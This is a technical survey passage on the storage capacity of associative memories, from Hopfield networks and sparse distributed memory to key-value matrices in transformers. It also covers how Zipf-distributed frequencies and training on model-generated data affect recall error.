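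A transformer stops after the first update. At β = 5 this gives (0.96, 0.10), a mixture of 69% A and 31% B. Further updates would produce an even mixture. One update is enough only if the pattern is well separated from the others. Ramsauer and colleagues measured separation as the gap between a pattern's inner product with itself and its largest inner product with any other pattern. They proved that, for a cue close enough to the pattern, the error after one update falls exponentially with β times this gap.

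"Hopfield Networks is All You Need" sorted the attention heads of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, by how many tokens each head averages. For each head, the paper counted the fewest softmax weights that add up to 0.9 and took the median over many sequences. Heads in the lower layers often needed more than half the tokens. The middle layers had many heads that averaged between an eighth and half of the tokens, and many others that used at most one in 32. In the last layers, most heads fell between those two groups. The counts show how concentrated attention is, but they come from single updates, so they can't show that a head is near a fixed point of the energy.

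### Sparse distributed memory

Sparse distributed memory, an older model, produces nearly the same weights as softmax attention without an exponential in its rules. Pentti Kanerva published it in 1988 as a model of human long-term memory. *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* (Kanerva, 1992) describes a version with 1,000-bit addresses. There are 2^1000 possible addresses, so the memory has physical storage at only a random sample of them, such as a million "hard locations." Each location has a fixed address and one counter for every bit of the data.

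To store a word at address x, the memory activates every hard location whose address differs from x in at most a set number of bits, the activation radius. A radius of 451 bits activates about one location in a thousand. Each active location has one counter per bit of the word, and it adds 1 to the counter if the bit is 1 and subtracts 1 if the bit is 0. To read at an address, the memory activates locations by the same rule, sums their counters for each bit and outputs 1 wherever the total is positive. The counters form an outer-product memory whose cues are the patterns of active locations. The original addresses only select those locations.

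A read at a slightly wrong address still activates many of the locations that hold the stored word. Kanerva stored nine copies of a 256-bit picture of a circle, each with 20% noise and at its own address. When he used a tenth noisy copy as the cue, the memory returned a cleaner circle than any of the stored copies, and using that result as the next cue removed nearly all the remaining noise.

Each stored word's influence on a read depends on how many locations are within the radius of both its address and the cue. Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, showed that this overlap falls roughly exponentially with the distance between the address and the cue. Counting the shared addresses for 64-bit words and a radius of 11 gives the following.

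| Bits by which cue and stored address differ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses within the radius of both (billions) | 928 | 312 | 132 | 56 | 23 | 9 |

Every two extra bits cut the overlap to between 34% and 43% of its previous value, whereas a true exponential would cut it by the same factor each time. For vectors of length one, the number of differing bits corresponds to 32 × (1 − cosine), so an exponential in distance is also an exponential in the cosine. Dividing by the total turns it into softmax. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the overlaps up to 10 bits gives a β of about 14. The fit fails at larger distances, and the overlap is zero beyond 22 bits, but words at those distances have almost no weight.

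To test the idea, Bricken and Pehlevan examined translation models that scale queries and keys to length one and learn β for each head. The learned values ranged from 10 to 25, within the span of β for three optimal memories. One stores the most patterns (with a radius of 5 bits), one gives the clearest signal (11 bits) and one tolerates the noisiest cues (15 bits). Estimates for GPT-2 largely agreed, although Bricken and Pehlevan had to infer its β from the size of its attention scores. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the three optima cover a wide range and assume random patterns, which trained keys are not. Bricken and Pehlevan themselves call the optima a weak reference.

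### Similarity, separation and projection

*Universal Hopfield Networks* (Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues, 2022) describes all these models as the same three operations. The memory scores the cue against every stored pattern (similarity), exaggerates the differences between the scores (separation), and uses the results to weight a sum of outputs (projection). The memory completes patterns if the outputs are the stored patterns, and recalls the vectors paired with them if the outputs are different vectors, as in attention.

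| Memory | Similarity | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Hopfield network | Inner product | None |
| Sparse distributed memory | Number of differing bits | Threshold |
| Dense associative memory | Inner product | Polynomial |
| Modern Hopfield network | Inner product | Softmax |

In an extreme case of this scheme, separation keeps only the highest score. Such a memory has unlimited capacity for perfect cues, since a stored pattern always matches itself best. In practice, it fails when a damaged cue best matches the wrong pattern. In tests with stored photographs and other images, memories with weak separation failed quickly as the number of images grew. Millidge and colleagues also found that when the cue was a half-masked image, measuring similarity by the sum of absolute pixel differences worked substantially better than using the inner product on the most complex images.

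Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, start from the outer-product memory and distinguish keys, which are used to find an item, from values, which hold its content. Keys, like the entries in a library index, only need to be easy to tell apart. Recall from an outer-product memory sums the stored values, each weighted by the inner product of its key and the query, so it amounts to attention without softmax.

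The same description fits trained weights. Gershman and colleagues review a proof that a linear layer trained by gradient descent computes its initial output plus a sum of this form, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. This sum has no softmax, so the exponential capacity of the modern Hopfield network does not carry over to the layer.

### What the equivalence proves

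Attention matches the Hopfield update exactly in its algebra, but the stored patterns are usually the tokens of the current text. When a model reads "The capital of France is," the keys in its attention heads come from those five words. Paris is not among them, so the lookup cannot retrieve it from them, however large its capacity. The model has to get the answer from weights learned in training, such as the matrices that produce the keys and values or the MLP layers, which also work somewhat like key-value memories. *Spiking Sequence Machines and Transformers* (Bose, 2026) points out that attention can associate items in the text without changing any parameter.

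A network can instead keep its patterns permanently. Ramsauer and colleagues built layers whose stored patterns are trainable weights, so they hold information from training. Storing N patterns of d entries takes Nd numbers, and storing separate values takes as many again. The outer-product memory avoids this growth by adding all its pairs into one d-by-d matrix. With softmax, each pair's weight depends on all the scores, so no single matrix can replace the list of pairs. Lucibello and Mézard note that computation grows too, since evaluating the energy of exponentially many patterns takes exponentially many operations.

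For 64 two-valued units, the limit of 2^(d/2) is about 4.3 billion patterns. Listing them takes 275 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, although the state has only 64 bits. Exponential capacity in d therefore means that a short query can pick out one item from a very long list, not that a fixed number of parameters can hold exponentially many facts.

Polynomial memories can replace the list of stored patterns with a table of weights, but they need more connections. For n = 3, the table has one weight for every triple of units, or d³ weights in total. It stores on the order of d² patterns of d bits each, so the information per weight stays about constant as d grows. In *Capacity for Patterns and Sequences in Kanerva's SDM*, Keeler found that, in his approximation, the stored information is proportional to the number of connections, with the same constant for sparse distributed memory and Hopfield-type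 networks of every order.

*A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) presents a network whose capacity grows exponentially with its number of hidden units, whereas capacity in an earlier design by Krotov and Hopfield grew at most linearly. By the counting argument, a network with weights of limited precision still cannot store exponentially many arbitrary patterns, so most of this network's patterns must follow from a shared structure.

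A plain matrix can store facts using fewer numbers than a list of pairs. In 768 dimensions, the list takes 1,536 numbers per pair. A d-by-d matrix holds on the order of d²/ln d pairs under top-1 retrieval, which for d = 768 is about 89,000 pairs, or roughly seven weights per pair. This comparison overstates the matrix's advantage because it leaves out the embeddings, and because the matrix only has to identify each answer, while the list reproduces it in full.

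## How many pairs one matrix can hold: the Gaussian key–value model

Crosstalk of about √N/d suggests that a matrix can hold close to d² pairs. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces this estimate with an exact threshold for the best possible matrix, in a model where all the vectors are random.

### The model

The memory stores N pairs, each with its own input vector e_i and output vector u_i. All 2N vectors are independent. Their entries are Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/d, so their lengths are close to one. Top-1 retrieval requires

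u_iᵀWe_i > u_jᵀWe_i for every i and every j ≠ i

A single d-by-d matrix W must therefore satisfy N(N − 1) inequalities. W may depend on the vectors in any way, so an upper limit on N applies to every storage rule and training method. In the model, all pairs count equally and no two inputs share an output. If inputs could share outputs, capacity can fall to the order of d.

The entries within a vector need not be independent. Giorlandino and colleagues point out that if the inputs or outputs vary more in some directions than in others, a change to W can compensate exactly, so the threshold stays the same. A component common to all inputs, like the one Luisto measured in GPT-2's embeddings, reduces the number of dimensions the best matrix can use by at most one, because W can map that direction to zero.

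### Where the logarithm comes from

In a Hebbian matrix, the correct output scores about 1. Each wrong output has a roughly Gaussian score with mean zero and standard deviation √N/d. The largest of N independent Gaussian values typically lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, so the strongest competitor scores about √(2N ln N)/d. Setting this equal to 1 gives

d² = 2N ln N

The threshold is at a load of 1/2, where the load is N ln N / d². The logarithm appears because the correct output must score higher than every competing output, and the highest of many competing scores is well above a typical one.

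Giorlandino and colleagues reach the same scale with a counting argument. If W is chosen without looking at the vectors, each of the N outputs is equally likely to score highest for a given input, so W recalls any one pair with probability 1/N. If the pairs were independent, it would recall all N pairs with probability N^(−N), or exp(−N ln N). W has d² adjustable entries to offset this small probability, so solutions should run out when N ln N reaches some multiple of d², though the argument does not determine which multiple.

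### What the Hebbian matrix achieves

Nichani and colleagues proved that the Hebbian matrix recalls every pair, with high probability, if d² exceeds a constant times N(ln N)⁴. The margin by which the correct output beats one particular competitor has mean 1 and variance about 2/d + 2N/d². They bounded the probability that this margin is negative and summed the bounds over all comparisons. The fourth power comes from a general-purpose bound that is loose here. For 1,000 pairs, (ln N)⁴ is about 330 times ln N. They also showed that recall survives if each weight is rounded to a number of bits proportional to ln d.

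Barnfield and colleagues lowered the requirement to d² > 8N ln N, which is still four times the simple estimate. The estimate treats every correct score as 1, but crosstalk affects correct scores as well, with the same standard deviation of √N/d. Among N pairs, the unluckiest correct score falls about √(2 ln N) standard deviations below 1, while its strongest competitor lies about as far above zero. The correct output still wins only if

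1 > 2√(2N ln N)/d

which rearranges to d² > 8N ln N. The proof reaches the same constant by multiplying the failure probability of one comparison, about exp(−d²/4N), by the roughly N² comparisons. According to Barnfield and colleagues, no better constant is possible for the Hebbian matrix.

When d² is between 2N ln N and 8N ln N, the Hebbian matrix still recalls all but a vanishing fraction of the pairs. This range spans a factor of four, compared with a factor of two for the corresponding range in the Hopfield network.

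### The exact threshold

Since only a few pairs fail in this range, Barnfield and colleagues repaired only those. They set aside a small block of the d dimensions and stored all N pairs in the rest with the Hebbian rule. They then added to the reserved block the outer product of every pair whose margin was below a small positive tolerance, with a larger weight for a worse margin. The reserved block holds few pairs, so it adds little crosstalk. Its coordinates are also independent of those that determined which pairs failed, so the corrections do not systematically favour the wrong answers. This construction recalls every pair whenever d² exceeds 2N ln N by any fixed percentage and N is large enough.

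The repair is impractical because the reserved block takes up a fraction (ln N)^(−1/8) of the dimensions. This fraction is 79% for N = 1,000 and falls to 10% only when ln N reaches 100 million. The construction proves that a suitable matrix exists for very large N, but evidence about matrices of ordinary size has to come from experiments.

Below the threshold, no matrix works. A one-dimensional example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose three outputs are the numbers 1, 2 and 3. W is then a single number, and output 2's score is always the average of the other two, so no W can make it higher than both.

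The general proof is based on finding such contradictions among all N(N − 1) requirements. For each comparison, define the matrix A_ij = (u_i − u_j)e_iᵀ. Output i scores higher than output j on cue e_i exactly when the sum of the products of matching entries in W and A_ij is positive. Suppose a weighted sum of the A_ij, with positive weights, is the zero matrix. If W satisfied all the requirements, the sum of the products of matching entries in W and this weighted sum would be positive. But it must be zero because every entry of the weighted sum is zero, so no such W exists.

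Barnfield and colleagues found suitable weights in two steps. They first gave extra weight to competitors that closely resemble a linear prediction of the correct output. Below the threshold, each input has enough of these competitors for the weighted sum to come close to zero. They then made small adjustments to cancel the remainder while keeping every weight positive.

Each pair carries log₂ N bits, so the threshold load of 1/2 corresponds to 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72, bits per parameter, not counting the embeddings. The Hebbian matrix reaches a quarter of this, about 0.18 bits per parameter.

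### How the best matrix spends its capacity

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, in *Sharp storage capacity of a simplified model of linear associative memory*, studied a "decoupled" model in which each input has its own freshly drawn set of N outputs. In the original model, all inputs share the same outputs, so the requirements for different inputs are strongly correlated. Decoupling makes the requirements far easier to analyse. For the decoupled model, the replica method, the non-rigorous technique behind the Hopfield limit of 0.138d, gives a threshold load of 1/2.

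Both groups independently conjectured this value for the original model. Barnfield and colleagues proved that conjecture in August 2026, and Giorlandino and colleagues built on that approach to prove the same value for the decoupled model. Before the proofs, the main evidence that the models agree came from numerical comparisons, in which matrices trained on either one had nearly identical accuracy at every load and similar singular values. These comparisons stopped at 150 dimensions because the decoupled model needs N² output vectors.

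Multiplying a solution by a positive number gives another solution, so the solutions form a cone. In the same calculation, this cone narrows as the load rises towards 1/2, until two randomly chosen solutions point in almost the same direction.

The best matrix beats the Hebbian one because it does not raise correct scores that are already high enough. Measured in standard deviations of the wrong scores, the highest wrong score is about √(2 ln N), or 3.7 for N = 1,000. At the Hebbian limit of 8N ln N, correct scores average 7.4, twice that level, because they vary so much that a lower average would leave some pairs below 3.7. At the threshold for the best matrix, correct scores are all close to 3.7.

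Giorlandino and colleagues saw this pattern in trained matrices with 150 dimensions. The wrong scores stayed Gaussian at every load examined, so training had stored the pairs by raising the correct scores rather than lowering the wrong ones. The correct scores varied much less than the wrong ones below capacity, but their spread grew markedly above capacity.

### Matrices of limited rank

Transformers often build a d-by-d matrix as the product of two thinner ones, as in the key-query and output-value matrices of an attention head. If the inner dimension is m, the product has rank at most m, which means that its outputs span at most m directions. Nichani and colleagues showed that such a matrix can hold a number of pairs proportional to md, apart from logarithmic factors. Giorlandino and colleagues found the exact threshold load as a function of the rank fraction m/d:

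threshold load = ½ ∫ σ² ρ(σ) dσ, with ρ(σ) = (1/π)√(4 − σ²)

Here ρ is the distribution of the singular values of a large random matrix, which range from 0 to 2. The integral covers only the largest fraction m/d of the singular values.

| Rank fraction | Threshold load | Share of full-rank load | Weights in the two thin matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 62% | 0.5d² |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 89% | d² |
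| 1 | 0.50 | 100% | 2d² |

The paper's figure gives 0.46 for a rank fraction of 0.5, but the formula gives 0.447.

Capacity falls more slowly than rank because the largest singular values matter most. The construction keeps the m largest singular values of the Hebbian matrix and repairs the weakest pairs as before. At half rank, truncation lowers both the correct scores and the variance of the wrong scores to 89% of their former values, so the threshold load falls by only 11%. An attention head with 64 dimensions in a model with d = 768 has a rank fraction of 1/12. The formula gives it a threshold load of about 0.13, or 27% of the full-rank load, with a sixth as many weights as a full matrix.

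Giorlandino and colleagues proved that a working matrix of the given limited rank exists below the threshold in both models, but they ruled one out above the threshold only in the decoupled model. In the original model, a half-rank matrix might still work at loads between 0.447 and 0.5. The proof by contradictory requirements cannot settle this because it excludes either matrices of every rank or none. The proof for the decoupled model handles rank, but it relies on each input having independent competitors. In experiments, accuracy in the two models fell at indistinguishable loads for all three rank fractions.

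### Why trained matrices store more than the formula predicts

The leading-order formulas give the following dimensions for 1,000 pairs.

| Matrix | Formula for d² | d for N = 1,000 | Weights per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian | 8N ln N | 235 | 55 |
| Best possible | 2N ln N | 118 | 14 |
| Best possible, with conjectured correction | N(2 ln N − 3 ln ln N) | 90 | 8 |

The proofs hold in the limit of large N and d, so the first two rows are estimates for N = 1,000 rather than guarantees. Trained matrices of ordinary size store noticeably more pairs than 2N ln N allows. One reason is that √(2 ln N) overstates the largest of N Gaussian values. For 1,000 values it gives 3.72, but the average maximum is 3.24. This correction alone reduces d from 118 to just over 102.

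Barnfield and colleagues conjecture the larger correction in the last row. It comes from a simplified model that replaces the N² matrices u_je_iᵀ, which determine the scores, with independent random ones. To test the conjecture, they trained matrices of seven sizes with cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting tokens, and a very weak penalty on large weights. As that penalty approaches zero, the matrix that minimizes this loss recalls every pair whenever any matrix can. Near capacity the margins become tiny and the weights have to grow, so they used the peak in weight size to locate the threshold. The conjectured coefficient of the ln ln N term is −3, and their fit gave −2.97.

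Giorlandino and colleagues instead trained matrices with 24 to 512 dimensions and searched for the largest number of pairs that each recalled without error. The threshold load was above 1/2 at these sizes and fell slowly as d grew. Extrapolating from the matrices with at least 180 dimensions gave a threshold of 0.50 ± 0.01 for infinite d.

If the conjecture is right, the threshold load approaches its limit of 1/2 very slowly and would come within 10% of it only at around 10^30 pairs. A matrix with d = 1,000 would hold about 66,700 pairs, at a load of 0.74, compared with 46,500 from the leading-order formula. For GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the conjecture gives about 41,600 pairs and the leading-order formula about 28,700. The cruder estimate d²/ln d, which leaves out constant factors, gives 89,000, two to three times as many as these formulas give.

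### Accepting a list of candidates

A matrix inside a transformer does not always have to identify the answer alone, because later layers may be able to choose among several strong candidates. Barnfield and colleagues therefore studied a weaker requirement, that the correct output rank within the top fraction r of all outputs. Because this is hard to optimise directly, they used a stricter requirement, the Tail-Average Margin, under which the correct score must exceed the average of the top fraction r of competing scores. A score above this average must also exceed the lowest score in that group, so the correct output ranks within the top fraction r.

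With r fixed, the logarithm disappears and capacity is proportional to d². The threshold is

N/d² = 1 / [(1 + b²)Φ(b) + bφ(b)]

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian, and b is the average of its top fraction r. The denominator is the mean of (b − G)² over Gaussian values G below b, with values above b counted as zero. It can be read as the average cost of lifting a random score to b, when scores that are already high enough cost nothing. The matrix can afford a total cost of d². For top-1 retrieval, b is about √(2 ln N) and each pair costs about 2 ln N, which leads back to d² = 2N ln N. How capacity changes between the two cases, as r shrinks towards 1/N, is an open question.

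For the top tenth, b = 1.755 and the threshold is N/d² = 0.246. With d = 1,000, the matrix can hold about 246,000 pairs, compared with 46,500 under top-1 retrieval at leading order. The guarantee covers all but a vanishing fraction of the pairs. It is conservative, since at the threshold the correct outputs rank at or above the 96th percentile.

Even so, the top 4% of 246,000 outputs is a list of nearly 10,000 candidates, and most correct outputs score very close to the cutoff. A model that picked the highest-scoring output would get almost every answer wrong. The larger capacity is useful only if a later computation can narrow the list considerably.

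For a Hebbian matrix at the same N/d², Barnfield and colleagues' approximation for the scores puts the median correct output near the 98th percentile, higher than in the optimised matrix, but leaves about 23% of the correct outputs outside the top tenth. Optimisation again lowers unnecessarily high scores to raise the lowest ones. In simulations with 400 dimensions, the measured thresholds closely followed the formula, and in further tests with 600 dimensions, the ranks matched the predicted distribution.

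### Adding a hidden layer

The product of two matrices cannot hold more pairs than one full matrix, however large the inner dimension, because it is still a d-by-d matrix. The nonlinear function in an MLP removes this limit. Nichani and colleagues proved that an MLP with m hidden units can hold N pairs under top-1 retrieval if md exceeds N times a power of ln N, so its capacity grows with m even when d is fixed. Unlike their theorem for a single matrix, this one allows inputs to share outputs.

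The construction uses the hidden layer to make similar inputs easier to tell apart. Each hidden unit i has a random weight vector w_i and computes σ(w_i·e), where σ is the nonlinear function. The second layer stores every pair by adding the output vector u_x to the weights of each hidden unit, scaled by h_k(w_i·e_x)/m. Here h_k is the k-th Hermite polynomial, one of a family of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian distribution. Averaged over many hidden units, the product of h_k(w_i·e_x) and σ(w_i·e) depends only on the k-th power of the overlap between the two inputs. Apart from a constant factor, the MLP's output for input e is therefore approximately

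F(e) ≈ Σ_x (e_x·e)^k u_x

With k = 1, this is the Hebbian matrix. As in a dense associative memory, higher powers leave the signal at 1 and shrink all the other overlaps. For d = 768, a typical overlap of 0.036 falls to 0.0013 when k = 2 and to 0.00005 when k = 3.

Higher powers can't reduce crosstalk indefinitely, because a finite number of hidden units only approximates the average. Up to constants, the crosstalk variance has two main terms, N/d^(k+1) from the remaining overlaps and N/(md) from the approximation. Once d^k exceeds m, the approximation term dominates and only more hidden units reduce the crosstalk, which is why capacity scales with md. In a standard transformer m is 4d, so k = 2 is enough by this measure.

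The theorem gives a scaling law but not a usable number. It assumes that σ is a polynomial of sufficiently high degree, and the power of ln N in the required size can be large. The full proof also adjusts the first layer slightly instead of leaving it random. Nichani and colleagues tested the scaling with ReLU networks, which set negative values to zero and so fall outside the theorem. They trained both layers and found the largest N at which accuracy reached 99%. The required md grew in proportion to N ln N when every input had its own output, and in proportion to N when all the inputs shared 32 outputs.

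## Storing pairs of unequal frequency: the outer-product memory under Zipf's law

The thresholds for Gaussian pairs apply when a matrix must recall every pair, however rare. Cabannes and colleagues instead calculated the error rate of an outer-product memory when the frequencies of its cues follow Zipf's law. This rate depends mainly on each pair's weight in the matrix and on how many cues share an answer.

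### The model

The memory has N inputs and M possible outputs, and each input x has one correct output f(x). Inputs are numbered by frequency, so input x has probability p(x) = Cx^(−α), where C makes the probabilities sum to one. The matrix is the usual sum of outer products, except that each pair now has its own weight q(x):

W = Σ_x q(x) u_f(x) e_xᵀ

The embeddings are random and fixed, and the memory returns the output with the highest score. The error is the probability of a wrong answer when the input is drawn from p, so failing on a rare input adds little to it. Most of the simulations use 100 inputs and five outputs, and the correct output for input x is the remainder when x is divided by five.

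Three formulas below use the sign ≍, which means "equal up to a constant factor." They hold for α above 1 and an unlimited number of inputs.

### Pairs missing from the training data

Even a memory of unlimited size fails on inputs it has never seen. After T random samples, input x is still unseen with probability (1 − p(x))^T, so the expected error is

Σ_x p(x)(1 − p(x))^T ≍ T^(−1+1/α)

An input has probably appeared among the T samples if Tp(x) exceeds 1, which holds for ranks up to about T^(1/α). Inputs beyond rank k have a combined probability proportional to k^(−(α−1)), and setting k = T^(1/α) gives the formula. For α = 2, the error is about 0.69/√T, or 0.7% after 10,000 samples, and reducing it to a tenth of that takes 100 times as many samples. Hutter (2021) had already derived this learning curve for a learner that memorises every example.

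### Signal and noise with unequal weights

With unlimited data, the remaining errors come from crosstalk. Suppose all vectors have length one and the cue is e_x. The correct output then scores q(x) from its own pair. A wrong output y receives crosstalk from every stored input whose answer is y, because all of those pairs add multiples of the same vector u_y. Each contributes its weight times an overlap of about 1/√d with a random sign. Together they typically add √(Q_y/d), where Q_y is the sum of q(x′)² over the inputs x′ whose answer is y. The memory therefore recalls x roughly when

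d q(x)² > Q_max

where Q_max is the largest Q_y. Cabannes and colleagues proved a version of this condition in both directions. Apart from small terms, the error is at most the total probability of the inputs for which dq(x)² is below Q_max times a logarithmic factor. It is at least one-twentieth of the total probability of the inputs for which 3(d + 1)q(x)² is no larger than Q_max.

### Three storage rules

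Doubling every weight doubles both the signal and the noise, so only relative weights matter. The only way to strengthen one pair's signal is to raise its weight, which adds noise to the recall of the others.

The simplest rule gives every pair the same weight. If five outputs are equally common, Q_max is N/5, which grows with the number of inputs while the signal stays at 1. With d = 1,000 and more than about 15,000 inputs, each input fails at least one time in twenty, and the most common inputs are no less likely to fail than the rarest.

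A second rule sets each weight equal to the pair's frequency, q(x) = p(x). This prevents overflow, because the sum of p(x)² stays finite however many inputs there are. But crosstalk from the common pairs now exceeds the signal of the rarer ones. If α = 2, the tenth most common pair has a hundredth of the first pair's weight. In 1,000 dimensions, crosstalk from the first pair alone is typically about 3% of that pair's weight, three times the tenth pair's signal. Only pairs up to a rank of about d^(1/2α) are recalled correctly, which gives an error of d^(−(α−1)/2α). One gradient step on a very large batch produces roughly these weights.

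The third rule stores only the k most frequent inputs and gives them equal weight. Q_max is then proportional to k, so k can rise to about d, or d/ln d if the logarithmic factor is included, before the memory overflows. The error is the total probability of the inputs that are not stored, about d^(−(α−1)).

The table also includes a rule between the first two, which weights each pair by the square root of its frequency. Under the same condition, its error is d^(−(α−1)/α). The last three errors leave out constant factors.

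| Weight of each pair | Inputs recalled for α = 2, d = 1,000 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all inputs | None reliably if N is much larger than d | Above 0.05 |
| Frequency | About 6 | 0.18 |
| Square root of frequency | About 32 | 0.03 |
| Equal for the top d, zero for the rest | About 1,000 | 0.001 |

In simulations with 1,000 inputs, the errors followed 0.35d^(−1/4) for frequency weighting and 3.5/d for the third rule. With these constants, the third rule's error at d = 1,000 is about 18 times smaller (0.0035 versus 0.062), compared with 178 times in the table. The third rule's constant is large mainly because the simulation stored only the d/8 most frequent inputs, to stay safely below overflow.

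Cabannes and colleagues proved that no choice of weights can improve on d^(−(α−1)) for every possible assignment of answers. The proof assumes random embeddings, weights chosen without regard to the answers, and one answer shared by a fixed fraction of the inputs, so it does not cover a matrix trained on the actual answers. In simulations, trained matrices made fewer errors than the third rule, though their error seemed to fall with d at the same rate.

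When both data and memory are limited, the two errors add:

error ≍ T^(−1+1/α) + d^(−(α−1))

The terms are equal when T is about d^α, which is a million samples for α = 2 and d = 1,000. Beyond that, more data helps little unless the matrix also grows.

### Why the limit is d pairs here and nearly d² elsewhere

In the Gaussian model, a matrix of the same size holds on the order of d²/ln N pairs, rather than about d, because inputs in that model never share an output.

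Suppose the matrix stores N pairs with equal weight, divided evenly among M outputs. The crosstalk on a wrong output has two sources. About N/M of the stored inputs have that output as their answer, and they contribute a variance of N/(Md). The rest have other answers, whose vectors overlap only slightly with that output's vector, and they contribute a variance of about N/d². For 10,000 pairs and d = 1,000, the crosstalk compares with a signal of 1 as follows:

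| Possible outputs | Variance from inputs that share the output | Variance from all other inputs | Typical crosstalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.01 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

With five outputs, crosstalk exceeds the signal. With 10,000 distinct outputs, the load is 0.09, below the Hebbian limit of 1/8, so the matrix should recall nearly every pair. The theorem of Cabannes and colleagues accounts for both sources of noise, and it also allows about d² pairs when outputs are distinct, up to logarithmic factors.

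The limit for shared outputs holds for any choice of weights. The scores depend on W only through the M vectors u_yᵀW, one per output, which contain Md numbers. With five outputs and d = 1,000, the answers depend on only 5,000 numbers, although the matrix has a million weights. By the usual counting argument, at limited precision the matrix can store only on the order of Md arbitrary pairs. Once M reaches d, the vectors can involve every weight, and the limit rises to the order of d². A matrix that stores each country's continent therefore has a much lower limit than one that stores each country's capital.

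Frequency weighting limits storage even when every input has its own output. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* proves that a single step of gradient descent still recovers only about the d^(1/2α) most frequent pairs in this case, and simulations with 100,000 pairs match this result. The noise comes from a few very common pairs, so it makes no difference whether the rare ones share outputs. With equal weights, a Hebbian matrix with d = 1,000 could hold roughly the 13,000 most frequent pairs. If α = 2, the remaining pairs make up about 0.005% of occurrences.

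### Error as a function of parameter count

Comparing these laws with the information-theoretic limit requires writing them in terms of the number of parameters, P. Nichani and colleagues' lower bound on the loss is of order B^(1−α) for B bits, which becomes P^(1−α) if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits. A d × d matrix has P = d² parameters, so the exponents of the other laws are halved when written in terms of P.

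| Memory | Error or loss | Parameters needed for a tenfold reduction, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency weighting | P^(−(α−1)/4α) | 100 million times as many |
| Top d inputs, shared outputs | P^(−(α−1)/2) | 100 times as many |
| Information bound | P^(−(α−1)) | 10 times as many |

The comparison is loose because the bound is on cross-entropy loss, while the other two rows give the share of wrong answers. No row includes the embeddings in its count. Up to logarithmic factors, a matrix can match the bound's exponent if each input has a different output. Nichani and colleagues' MLP construction can match it even when inputs share outputs, by storing the most frequent pairs.

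The same exponent appears in the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues (2023), which treats a language model's abilities as separate units called quanta. As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarises it, language models learn quanta in descending order of frequency, which makes the exponent for model size α − 1. Cabannes and colleagues find the same exponent in d, with each stored pair corresponding to a quantum. The two models agree on how error scales with the number of parameters P only if the number of stored units is proportional to P. The matrix with shared outputs stores about √P pairs, so its error falls with half that exponent in P.

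### Training data without its rare items

*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses the memory model to study the effects of training a language model on text generated by another model. Generated text tends to leave out rare items, both because some sampling methods deliberately discard unlikely tokens and because the generator's own training data is limited. Items beyond rank k = T₀^(1/α) rarely appear in a training set of T₀ samples, so a generator trained on that set can't reproduce them.

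If the training data stop at rank k, the error of the memory has three terms:

error ≍ T^(−(1−1/α)) + d^(−c) + k^(−(α−1))

The exponent c is (α − 1)/2α for frequency weighting and α − 1 for the best storage rule. The third term is new, and neither more samples nor a larger matrix can reduce it. If α = 2 and the generator learned from 10,000 samples, then k = 100 and the third term is 0.01, ignoring constants. A matrix with d = 1,000 could reach 0.001 on complete data, but here most of its capacity goes unused. If each generation of models trains on 10,000 samples from the one before, each adds another 0.01.

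Mixing in real data removes this floor, but only after a delay. If a share π of the samples is real, the error stays near the floor until T reaches about k^α/π, then falls again as if the model were training on the πT real samples alone. With k = 100, α = 2 and 2% real data, the delay is about 500,000 samples. Dohmatob and colleagues also considered adding real examples of rare items only. This restores the original rate if the added items start at the cut-off. If they start at a rank that is a fixed multiple of k, the gap leaves the floor in place.

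Simulations of the memory model confirmed the three-term law. Dohmatob and colleagues also trained transformers to find the greatest common divisor of two integers, where the answer k occurs with probability proportional to k^(−2). Models trained on another transformer's answers stopped improving early and never learned some of the rarer divisors. The researchers then fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 on Wikipedia text and then on its own output. More data helped less with each generation, but adding 2% of the original text restored much of the improvement. Both transformer experiments support the prediction about missing rare items, but they do not test the memory term because the researchers did not vary model size.

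### Real frequencies and trained models

Whether the power laws above describe language models depends first on the Zipf exponent α, because they all hold only if α exceeds 1. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, measured 0.935 for the tokens of WikiText-2 and 0.944 for those of OpenWebText. At such values, rare tokens together make up a large share of the text, so a memory that keeps only the most common tokens misses much of it.

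Enoch and Dohmatob worked out what replaces the power law in a related model, which predicts the next token from the current one using fixed random embeddings of dimension d and a fitted output matrix. They compared its squared error with that of a full table of next-token probabilities for a vocabulary of V tokens. For α > 1, the excess error due to limited d again falls as d^(−(α−1)). At α = 1, about ln(V/d)/ln V of the possible improvement is still missing. With OpenWebText's 50,257 tokens and d = 768, that is 39%, and each doubling of d reduces it by about six percentage points. Below α = 1, the missing share shrinks much only if d grows in proportion to the vocabulary. Measurements on both datasets closely matched the theory. This match shows how word frequencies affect a limited memory, but not that transformers scale in the same way, because the fitted model is linear and uses only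 one token of context.

Facts and skills may follow a steeper law than words. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) estimated an exponent of 1.23 from 65,026 concepts in a database of scholarly work, and they cite Michaud and colleagues' estimate of 1.24 for the quanta of a language model. Even at 1.24, the information bound requires about 15,000 times as many parameters to cut the loss to a tenth, but only ten times as many at α = 2. Predictions about real models therefore depend on measuring the exponent accurately.

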